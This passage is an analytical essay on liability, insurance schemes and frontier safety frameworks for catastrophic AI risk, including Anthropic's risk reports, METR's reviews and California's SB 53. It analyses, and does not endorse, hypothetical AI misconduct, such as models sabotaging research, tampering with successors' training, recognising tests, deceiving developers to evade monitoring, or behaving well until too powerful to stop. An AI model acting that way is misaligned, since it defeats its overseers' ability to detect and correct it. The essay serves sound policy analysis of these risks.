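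By contrast, an Illinois bill would protect frontier developers from liability if their models contributed to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or to at least $1 billion in property damage. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced Senate Bill 3444 on February 4, 2026, and OpenAI publicly backed it in April, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, reports that a company would qualify only if it had published safety and transparency reports and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. According to BillTrack50's summary of the bill, officially the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a company could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements.

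Anthropic supported a different Illinois bill, Senate Bill 3261. Fortune (2026) reports that the bill would require developers to publish safety plans, would set up a system for reporting catastrophic risks, and would make developers liable if their models cause death, injury or severe emotional distress to a child. Experts told Fortune in April that OpenAI's preferred bill was unlikely to pass.

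Under Senate Bill 3444, a developer whose carelessness killed 99 people could owe their families compensation, but if it killed 100 it might owe nothing. The bill's liability shield would begin at $1 billion in damage, which is only 0.2% of the example developer's assets. The company could easily pay that much, so the threat of liability would give it a reason to prevent the harm. A supporter could still argue that liability does little to deter the very largest disasters, and that the public would get safety reports in exchange for the shield. The shield also wouldn't protect a reckless company, so one that had publicly warned of the danger would be more likely to lose it than one that had said nothing.

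## Insurance and funds set aside for a catastrophe

Making a developer liable for a disaster does little for the victims if the developer can't pay. If developers had to carry insurance, as drivers must in nearly every American state, victims would receive some compensation even if the company went bankrupt. The company would pay an annual premium, which should rise if its work becomes more dangerous. It would also have to satisfy an insurer, which has a reason to inspect its customers because it loses money when they are careless.

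A duty to insure would also make it harder for a developer to describe the danger differently to insurers than it does in interviews. Under California law, an insurer can cancel a policy retroactively if the customer concealed a material fact. A company whose chief executive has publicly put the chance of catastrophe at 25% would therefore risk losing its coverage if it told an insurer that the danger was negligible.

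### Which risks insurers can cover

Insurance works best for losses like house fires. Suppose that 10,000 households each have a 0.1% chance a year of losing a $300,000 home. The insurer expects ten fires a year, costing $3 million, so it can cover its claims by charging each household $300. It adds a further charge for expenses and profit. If the fires are independent, a year with more than 20 of them should come about once in 600 years.

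Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) list the usual conditions for insurability in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. The risks should be numerous, similar and independent. Losses should be accidental, and each should have a clear time, place, cause and amount. The insurer should be able to calculate the chance of a loss and charge a premium that customers can afford. The lead author works for an AI insurance company and has an interest in finding AI insurable, but even they expect private insurers to offer almost no cover for AI disasters that cost more than $50 billion.

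Insurance requires losses to be independent of one another, but three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so a flaw in one model could hurt thousands of policyholders on the same day. Insuring the developers themselves is even harder because there are so few of them. If five developers each bought $16 billion of cover and each had a 0.1% chance a year of needing it, the fair premiums would total $80 million a year, and one payout would use up 200 years of premiums.

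Insurers also have no past AI catastrophes to learn from, and their data on smaller accidents go out of date quickly. According to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so last year's claims come from much weaker systems. Insurers could also struggle to establish the cause of a loss, such as whether a cyberattack began with a developer's model, a customer's software or a criminal's instructions.

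The size of the loss is the hardest problem. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) finds that the largest property and liability policies cover a few billion dollars, and that no company seems to have more than $20 billion of cover in total. American property and casualty insurers hold about $1.1 trillion beyond what they expect to pay in claims. Paying $1 million for each of a million deaths would use nearly all of that money, which insurers also need for disasters such as hurricanes.

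### Anthropic's warning and the insurers' retreat

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that any single insurer, and perhaps the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The company also said that its own policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*.

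Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The shortfall may have had more to do with the kind of claim than with its size, since many policies exclude deliberate infringement. Sellers also reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit.

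Few insurers responded publicly to Anthropic's warning. The head of cyber insurance at Liberty called it "a signal", according to Sellers' *Anthropic's IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is "a signal"* (2026). A Law360 headline, *Anthropic 'Existential Risk' Alert Could Rock Insurance Market*, suggested the reaction could be stronger. But insurers had already been pulling back from AI since 2025.

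Insurers were worried about *silent coverage*, where a policy never mentions AI but may still cover the harm it does. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent, so nobody had priced it. American consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits in 2025, up 140% from the year before. Since January 2026, new standard wording from the Insurance Services Office has let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own exclusions, and regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. The standard wording applies to any system that learns from data and can create text, images, audio, video or code, so it includes every frontier model.

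A few insurers now sell policies specifically for AI, with limits of up to $50 million, or one ten-thousandth of the example developer's assets. According to Trout, even before the new exclusions, existing policies almost certainly excluded warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, which are among the main ways an AI catastrophe might happen.

The insurers' retreat is only weak evidence about the risk of extinction, because they were reacting mostly to chatbots that invented refund policies, defamed companies or allegedly contributed to suicides. But it means a developer can't count on its own or its customers' ordinary policies to compensate the victims of a large accident.

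### How American nuclear insurance works

Nuclear power raised the same problem in the 1950s. Electric utilities refused to build reactors without insurance, and insurers would cover only a fraction of the possible damage. Congress responded by passing the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. It has amended the act several times since, and in 2024 it extended the act to 2065.

The act requires the operator of a large reactor to buy as much private insurance as the market offers, currently $500 million for each site. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, sells the policies. The policies cover whoever is legally responsible, including a supplier, so victims don't have to work out which company to sue. After a serious release of radiation, operators must also give up most of their legal defenses, and victims don't have to prove carelessness.

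If the damage exceeds $500 million, every operator in the country contributes, no matter whose reactor failed. Each owes up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge if claims and legal costs require it, in installments of no more than about $25 million a year. With about 95 reactors, that comes to

95 × $166 million ≈ $15.8 billion

The two layers together provide about $16.3 billion. Trout and colleagues put the second layer at about $13 billion, which was the total before regulators raised the payments for inflation in 2023. Operators don't set aside money for the second layer. They pay only after an accident, so it costs them almost nothing until then, and victims' compensation from it depends on the operators still being solvent.

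The $16.3 billion is also the most that victims can recover from the industry under the act. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the law caps liability at the maximum insurance available to nuclear operators. If damages exceed the cap, Congress has promised to take whatever action it considers necessary to compensate the public, which could include charging the industry more, but it hasn't guaranteed a specific amount. In 1957 the government promised up to $500 million on top of $60 million of private insurance, and it withdrew that promise for large reactors as the operators' pool grew. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the government as guarantor of last resort, which therefore fits the original act better than the current one.

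The system has never been severely tested. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and nobody has had to use the second layer. Japan's government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster, including dismantling the reactors, at more than 20 trillion yen (well over $100 billion). An American accident on that scale would leave Congress or the victims to pay most of the cost.

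### A $16 billion policy for the example developer

Suppose the law required the example developer to carry $16 billion of cover, about as much as the entire American nuclear industry. If the company had a 0.1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, the fair premium, which equals the expected payout, would be

0.001 × $16 billion = $16 million a year

The expense would be negligible for a company with assets of $500 billion. But the catastrophe in this example kills everyone, a loss of $8 quadrillion, so the policy would cover one part in 500,000 of the loss, or $2 per person.

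| Deaths | Loss at $1 million a life | Share that $16 billion covers |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $10 billion | All of it |
| 100,000 | $100 billion | 16% |
| 1 million | $1 trillion | 1.6% |
| 8 billion | $8 quadrillion | 0.0002% |

The real premium would be higher, because the policy would also pay for smaller disasters. If the developer had a further 1% chance a year of an accident costing at least $16 billion, the fair premium would rise to $176 million. Insurers also charge extra when they don't know the odds. After talking to several of them, Trout expects a few hundred million dollars of AI catastrophe cover to cost 6% to 10% of the limit each year. If an insurer would sell the example developer its policy at 10%, the developer would pay $1.6 billion a year.

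That might be enough to make its managers pay attention, but the premium would still not account for the worst outcomes, because an insurer that can lose at most $16 billion has no financial reason to care whether a disaster kills 16,000 people or everyone.

Copying the nuclear cap on liability would be dangerous. Without a cap, a catastrophe could cost the developer all $500 billion of its assets if courts still functioned afterward. At a 0.1% annual chance, that is an expected loss of $500 million a year. If the law capped the developer's liability at $16 billion and an insurer covered that amount, the developer would pay a $16 million annual premium and risk nothing more. Its financial incentive to prevent a catastrophe would fall by about 97%.

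Trout supports limiting developers' liability because this would make insurance cheaper, and thinks a high enough limit would do little harm. But a limit of $16 billion is far too low for a company this rich. Congress capped nuclear liability because utilities wouldn't build reactors otherwise, and that reason doesn't apply to AI developers, who are already building.

### Other ways to arrange the money

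Trout prefers a rule that would apply only to the few developers at the frontier and only to named catastrophes, such as attacks with biological weapons and failures of critical infrastructure. Each company would need at least $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer. It couldn't use a *pure captive*, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because the parent would still bear its own risk. Trout contrasts this with a rule requiring many more companies to carry perhaps $100 million of general cover. Insurers would probably satisfy that rule with policies that exclude catastrophes, so it would change very little.

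Trout expects private insurers to refuse coverage above about $500 million. The government could then push developers to form a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its customers, by threatening to make insurance companies create a more expensive pool. Nuclear operators formed a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, to cover damage to their own plants. It gives discounts to operators that do well in peer inspections.

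If five AI developers formed a mutual insurer and shared a $16 billion loss equally, each would owe $3.2 billion. Each would then have a financial stake in its rivals' behavior, including any reckless release that pushed the others into a race, a harm that ordinary liability largely fails to cover. But the members could all get into financial trouble at the same time, because a catastrophe caused by one company's AI would probably wipe out much of the value of the others just when they had to pay.

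Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from outside the industry. Investors put their money in a trust and receive a high rate of interest, but if a specified disaster happens, the trust uses the money to pay claims. Because the trust holds the cash from the start, these bonds are safe for victims and expensive for the company. They supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber insurance market. Some economists hope that the bonds' prices would reveal what investors think of AI risk. That might work for a $20 billion cyberattack, but it can't work for extinction, because investors who expected to die in the disaster wouldn't demand extra interest for the risk of losing their money.

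A government insurer could require developers to take part and charge them according to their risk. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes a fee for each large training run, based on the computing power involved and on a regular survey of experts, including the developers. To encourage honest answers, the survey would use a scoring rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and each answer then earns

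log (share of people who gave it ÷ share that respondents predicted)

If 30% of respondents say that the risk exceeds 1%, but respondents had predicted that only 15% would, that answer scores log 2. An answer that is rarer than predicted scores below zero. In theory, a person who expects most others to be honest does best by being honest too. Developers would still want to understate the risk to lower their fees, so officials could ignore a company's own answers when calculating what it owes. The company might then be tempted to exaggerate the risk so that its rivals pay more.

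The government has charged for this kind of protection before, but it based nuclear operators' indemnity fees on each plant's maximum power, so operators couldn't lower their fees by running plants more safely. Risk-based fees would fix that, but for extinction they would be too large to pay. At a 0.1% chance of extinction a year, the fair fee for the example developer would be $8 trillion. Like Weil's punitive damages, the full fee would in effect ban the company's work, and a government that charged much less would be ignoring most of the risk.

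A government couldn't pay for an extinction either, as Trout acknowledges, so the fee would really be a tax. Trout would spend it on safety research by topping up developers' contributions. A project's total budget would be the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16 million, of which the government would pay $12 million. If one developer gave $4 million alone, the government would add nothing. The formula favors research that many developers want, but a handful of them could easily exploit it by agreeing to back one another's projects.

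The last option is for the developer to post a bond by depositing its own money in advance. American coal companies do this before they open a surface mine and get the money back after they restore the land. In 1990 the economists Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings proposed a similar deposit for projects with uncertain environmental risks. A company would deposit the estimated cost of the worst-case damage, then recover money as it showed that the danger was smaller.

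No deposit could cover the worst case for AI. But with a $16 billion bond, unlike a $16 billion insurance policy, the developer would lose its own money in a disaster, so its incentive to be careful wouldn't depend on how well an insurer could measure its risk. The bond would also tie up money the developer could invest in its business. If that investment would earn six percentage points more than the bond, the bond would cost the developer $960 million a year, 60 times the fair premium.

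Regulators would also have to require developers to set money aside. Some states let large coal companies "self-bond", which means promising to pay for mine cleanup without setting anything aside. When three of the largest went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, they had more than $2 billion in self-bonds outstanding.

Compulsory cover of a few billion dollars, combined with a second layer shared among developers, looks the most practical of these arrangements. It would provide money for accidents of a plausible size and give developers a reason to watch one another. It shouldn't come with a cap on liability.

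### Do insurers make their customers safer?

People may take less care once somebody else will pay for their accidents. Economists call this *moral hazard*, and it could cancel out the benefits of insurance. A $16 billion policy would barely weaken the example developer's reasons to prevent the largest disasters, because if its liability were unlimited, a large enough catastrophe would still cost it all $500 billion of its assets. Unless the insurer watched it closely, a startup with $1 billion of assets and a $2 billion policy would have much less reason to be careful, because the policy would pay for accidents that would otherwise bankrupt it.

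Insurers can limit moral hazard by making customers pay the first part of any loss, charging careless ones more and refusing to cover those who skip basic precautions. Sometimes they also make a whole industry safer. Trout and colleagues give the example of American anesthesiologists, whose insurers began to share data on malpractice claims after premiums rose in the 1970s. Researchers used the data to write safety standards, and doctors who followed them paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though better monitoring equipment introduced in the same period also contributed.

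A study of leaking fuel tanks offers cleaner evidence. In the 1990s Michigan stopped paying for cleanups from a state fund and left tank owners to buy private insurance, at prices that depended on their equipment. In 2011 Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found that the change had cut leaks by more than 20%. This result supports risk-based premiums over a flat-rate government fund. But the insurers covered thousands of similar tanks and knew what made them leak, and insurers of frontier AI would have neither advantage.

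The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, however, point out that insurers in a competitive market may underprice risks to win customers, and that an insurer who pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a cheaper rival. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue that cyber insurers have struggled to judge how secure any particular company is, and expect AI insurers to do no better. Trout replies that premiums based only on a company's size and sector would still discourage it from releasing AI too widely, and that a single specialized insurer wouldn't lose customers to rivals. Both replies are reasonable, but premiums set that way wouldn't reward a developer for safer engineering.

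The record on pricing catastrophes is also mixed. According to Trout, a 1981 analysis calculated from nuclear insurers' premiums that the insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. A government-commissioned study had estimated once in 20,000 years, and later experience was closer to the insurers' estimate. Their accuracy may have been partly luck, because insurers routinely add a margin for what they don't know.

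Before September 11, 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Afterward, the price of each dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Trout concludes that insurers are fairly good at pricing dangers they have thought about and terrible at pricing those they haven't. Developers' public warnings should at least make an AI catastrophe a danger that insurers have thought about.

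### Money is no remedy for extinction

Insurance can't compensate anyone for extinction, but Trout argues that the precautions an insurer demands against smaller disasters should also make extinction less likely. This is plausible for some dangers. An insurer that had paid out after an attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably refuse to renew the policy until OpenAI isolated its tests properly, and better isolation would also help contain a more dangerous model.

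Insurance claims are a much less plausible guide to the danger from an AI that behaves well until it is too powerful to stop. Such a system would cause few accidents, so the insurer would lower the developer's premium every year. A good claims record would then be worse than no evidence, because it would reassure people about a danger it couldn't reveal.

An insurer's approval is therefore not enough to justify a 10% risk. Insurance is still worth requiring, because it would give the victims of a survivable disaster some money and might make that disaster less likely. But even Trout, who considers the nuclear system a success in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), doesn't argue that insurers could fully replace regulators. Someone other than the insurer still has to check for dangers that would never lead to an insurance claim.

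## What safety frameworks require, compared with the stated risk

For now, developers do most of this checking themselves. Each leading developer has a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic adopted the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon produced their own. The frameworks deal with particular dangers from particular models, and none starts from the probabilities of catastrophe that people at these companies have stated in public.

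### How a framework works

A framework starts with a *capability threshold*, a description of an ability that would make a model dangerous. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The developer then tests for that ability. It might give one group of volunteers the model and another only the internet, and ask experts to compare the plans they produce.

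When a model reaches the threshold, the developer has to apply certain safeguards. For weapons risks, Anthropic uses classifiers, which are programs that scan conversations and block dangerous ones, and security measures to stop thieves from copying the model's weights. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's policy also allows exceptions, such as letting trusted users work without the classifiers.

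A framework can fail at any of these steps. Testers can't ethically find out whether a novice would finish a weapon, so they measure something safer and hope that it is a good guide. A safeguard that a framework describes may also not be running. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for eleven months in one setting, which covered 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The policy obliges Anthropic to report noteworthy lapses like this one, which is among its more useful requirements.

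### The three frameworks

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3, September 2025 |
| Dangers with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, AI that undermines human control |
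| Role of an overall probability of catastrophe | None | None | None |
| Risk the company accepts | Whatever it thinks the benefits justify | Whatever remains once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | Whatever an internal body finds acceptable |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, and sometimes the board and a trust | Chief executive or a delegate, whom the board can overrule | Internal governance bodies |
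| How the company can relax its requirements | The board can rewrite the policy after consulting the trust | It can adjust safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar ones | It can revise the framework, and its own bodies judge what is adequate |

Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its safety framework as current on December 2. OpenAI's framework is older, but in May OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and the company was still applying it in August.

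None of the three companies has set a maximum level of risk, such as 1 in 10,000. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Before OpenAI releases a model that could substantially increase the risk of such harm, the safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" that risk. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* fairly criticizes the company for not specifying how sure it has to be that the safeguards work. Google DeepMind writes a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and then has to convince its own governance bodies.

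Anthropic's policy has changed the most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic dropped that promise in a February 2026 rewrite because it no longer wanted to be bound regardless of what its rivals did. It still lists demanding safeguards for each threshold, but now calls them recommendations for the whole industry that it can't commit to following alone. It does promise to publish a risk report every three to six months, explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. The new policy doesn't rule out a 10% risk if the company considers the benefits large enough.

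One provision comes close to connecting a stated probability with a duty. If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own are imposing a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must publish an analysis of its competitors' models and safeguards, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must also approve the report. Amodei's forecast of 10–25% sounds like a high risk across the industry, but the provision concerns the risk from systems that exist now, so he can keep giving that figure without triggering it.

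OpenAI's exception, which lets it relax safeguards in response to rivals, has conditions too. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. OpenAI would also have to conclude, by its own judgment, that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

Thresholds can still disrupt a developer's work. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the company's highest threshold for hacking. That threshold includes the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused parts of Astra's development, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). It acted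 because of tests on one model and didn't need anyone's estimate of the chance of extinction.

### Limits in other dangerous industries

Regulators of older industries do set numerical limits on risk. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive normally treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable when it is imposed on a member of the public. Below that limit, a company must still reduce the risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The regulator considers a risk of 1 in a million a year broadly acceptable.

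Spread evenly over ten years, the example developer's 10% risk comes to

1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.05% a year

Extinction would kill everyone, so this is also each person's own annual risk of dying in the catastrophe.

| Limit or goal | Per year | How many times larger a 1% risk is |
|---|---|---|
| UK limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| UK limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| UK "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in 1 million | 10,000 |
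| U.S. goal for damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor | 100 |
| U.S. goal for a large early release of radiation | 1 in 100,000 per reactor | 1,000 |
| U.S. goal for the accidental death of someone living near a nuclear plant | About 1 in 2 million | 20,000 |

Aviation regulators say that any system failure that would probably destroy a large plane should have a probability of about 1 in a billion per hour of flight. They chose this figure by assuming that a plane has about 100 such possible failures, which keeps the total risk near 1 in 10 million per hour. Someone who flies 50 hours a year would face an annual risk of about 1 in 200,000 from these failures, and the stated risk from AI is 2,000 times as large.

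The comparison changes if only the developer's own contribution to the risk counts. A contribution of a tenth of a percentage point over ten years is about 1 in 10,000 a year, which is the British limit for the public. But that limit applies to a single person's risk, and the same regulator is stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. It treats an accident that kills 50 or more as intolerable if its probability exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. If the limit on expected deaths stayed the same, an accident that killed 8 billion people would have to be rarer than 1 in 800 billion a year. The regulator never meant its rule to apply to accidents that large, and nobody could show that a company met such a limit. Still, the calculation suggests that a contribution of 1 in 10,000 a year to the risk of extinction would be far outside anything regulators accept elsewhere.

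Nuclear engineers can estimate risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, and aircraft manufacturers have records from many millions of flights. An AI company that adopted a limit of 1 in 10,000 would have no reliable way to check whether it was meeting that limit, and might produce whatever number it needed. That is a good reason not to judge compliance by a single calculated figure. But it doesn't excuse a developer whose own staff believe the risk is a hundred times the limit, because the developer would still need to explain how their estimate could be that far off.

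### When a forecast and a safety report conflict

A company can forecast a high risk from AI while judging that its current model is safe. Similarly, if each of the roughly 95 American nuclear reactors exactly met the goal for core damage, the chance of core damage in at least one of them would be about 1% a year. An operator could accept that forecast and still truthfully report that its own reactor met the goal.

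Suppose five AI developers each release four models a year for ten years, or 200 in all. If each model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 2%. Someone who puts the risk from the whole industry at 10% must expect the remaining 8 percentage points to come from other sources, such as reckless companies, governments or more dangerous future models. If the last 20 of the 200 models account for all 8 points, each adds 0.4 points, about 40 times the risk of an early model.

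That view would be coherent, but a developer that expects to build some of those last 20 models should be able to say what would make it stop rating the risk as low. Its framework should also prevent it from releasing such a model without much better safeguards. If a company's leaders predict a disaster from models that its framework would allow it to build, the company is contradicting itself, even if every safety report so far has been accurate.

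The conflict is more direct when both judgments are about the same model and the same event. If a company's head of alignment privately thought a particular model had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the company couldn't honestly publish a report rating that danger as low without mentioning his view.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", because the size of the risk depends on how developers build the technology and how societies govern it. He is right that a forecast doesn't make the outcome inevitable. But if the risk depends on developers' choices, a forecast of 10–25% is partly a prediction that some developers will choose badly. A developer that makes this forecast should say which bad choices it expects, including any of its own.

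### Anthropic's "low" rating

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low. Anthropic had called this risk "very low" in February. The main fear is that a model working inside the company could sabotage research or tamper with the training of its successors.

Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be able to do much serious harm without being noticed. It expects little harm from the kinds of misalignment it already knows about, and thinks it very unlikely that a model is severely misaligned in all situations without anyone having detected it. If a model did try to cause harm, Anthropic thinks its monitoring would probably limit the damage. It also lists weaknesses in this argument, including that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and that dangerous abilities could appear suddenly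 as models grow.

In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

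Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as fairly lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. The review is still more informative than the company's rating alone, because it shows which part of the argument supports the conclusion.

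An argument that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough gets weaker with every improvement, and Anthropic is working hard to improve its models. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is therefore compatible with a low risk rating in August 2026. Both would follow from the view that today's models are too weak to cause a catastrophe and that nobody knows how to make much stronger ones safe. A reader who saw only the low rating would not learn about the concern over stronger models.

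In an earlier report, in February, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from its models automating research as very low. METR (2026) criticized that report too, replying in May that the company hadn't adequately supported this conclusion and that its argument had significant problems with rigor. Anthropic would later announce the biggest change on this same danger.

### The threshold for AI-accelerated progress

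Anthropic has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, because a company with such AI might reach other dangerous capabilities before it had prepared for them. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic sees AI capabilities improving at twice the normal rate or expects them to, automated research plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

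Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of the methods each triple in a normal year, which multiplies effective computing power by nine. A year at double the rate would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81.

On November 10, Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that a day earlier the company had published a safety document in which it didn't consider its newest model, Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, since the safety document is about a single model and the November 10 statement is about where the company's research is heading. Counting expectations is also sensible, because by the time faster progress shows up in test results, the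 research behind it is already finished.

Outsiders can't easily check the expectation, though. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects, and it withheld its forecasts because publishing them could help competitors. METR, which had access to internal data, had reviewed the August report's section on automated research a few days before the announcement. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Zinner reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97, just below the required 2, while the public version gave only "less than a factor of 2". Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned toward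 thinking the company hadn't crossed the threshold in July.

Anthropic had also changed the definition on July 8, a week before the date the report covered. Under the new wording, the company doesn't meet the threshold if AI greatly speeds up its research but other factors slow progress enough to keep the overall pace the same. Anthropic's reason was that the threshold should identify runaway self-improvement, which would require an accelerating trend. That is reasonable, but a threshold does little to restrain a company that can redefine it shortly before measuring itself against it.

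Meeting the threshold triggers few fixed requirements. Anthropic plans to keep records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behavior by employees or models. It also plans ambitious research on security, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and better internal attempts to break its safeguards. Its recommendations for the industry go further. For example, a developer should be able to make a strong argument that even a malicious insider, including its chief executive, couldn't use its AI to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard unilaterally.

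The one firm requirement for outside scrutiny may not apply yet. Anthropic must get an external review if a risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold and the report's public version leaves out important information. Anthropic has announced that it met the threshold as a company, without naming a model that did. However, it deleted a sentence in its prospectus that said none of its current models exceeded the threshold. It says it is still evaluating the implications.

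If the models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, and the company expects those abilities to grow twice as fast as normal, the low rating could become outdated within months. A six-month gap between reports would then cover a year's worth of normal progress. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis within 30 days if it decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed, but it makes that decision itself.

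### What the law adds

California was the first American state to give these frameworks legal force. Its Senate Bill 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The strictest rules apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework, follow it, explain any significant change within 30 days, and regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

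Senate Bill 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as weapons of mass destruction or a model escaping its developer's control. The law covers much smaller disasters than Anthropic's policy, which is about threats to human existence or the stability of global systems. But the law doesn't require a developer to keep the risk below any particular level. A developer could believe that a model carried a 10% chance of catastrophe and still release it legally, as long as it followed its own framework and didn't mislead anyone.

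Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts only if somebody is injured or killed. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and reveals a materially greater catastrophic risk. These definitions exclude some informative near misses.

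Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties. These are capped at $1 million per violation, which is 1/500,000 of the example developer's assets. An early dispute showed how much depends on how a company words its framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the misalignment safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also act alone for long periods. California's suit against OpenAI in November relied on older, more general laws.

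Senate Bill 53 also prohibits a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. An executive's sincere forecast for the whole industry would rarely violate this rule, but a company could violate it by publishing a risk rating of "low" after its own experts had told it the rating was wrong.

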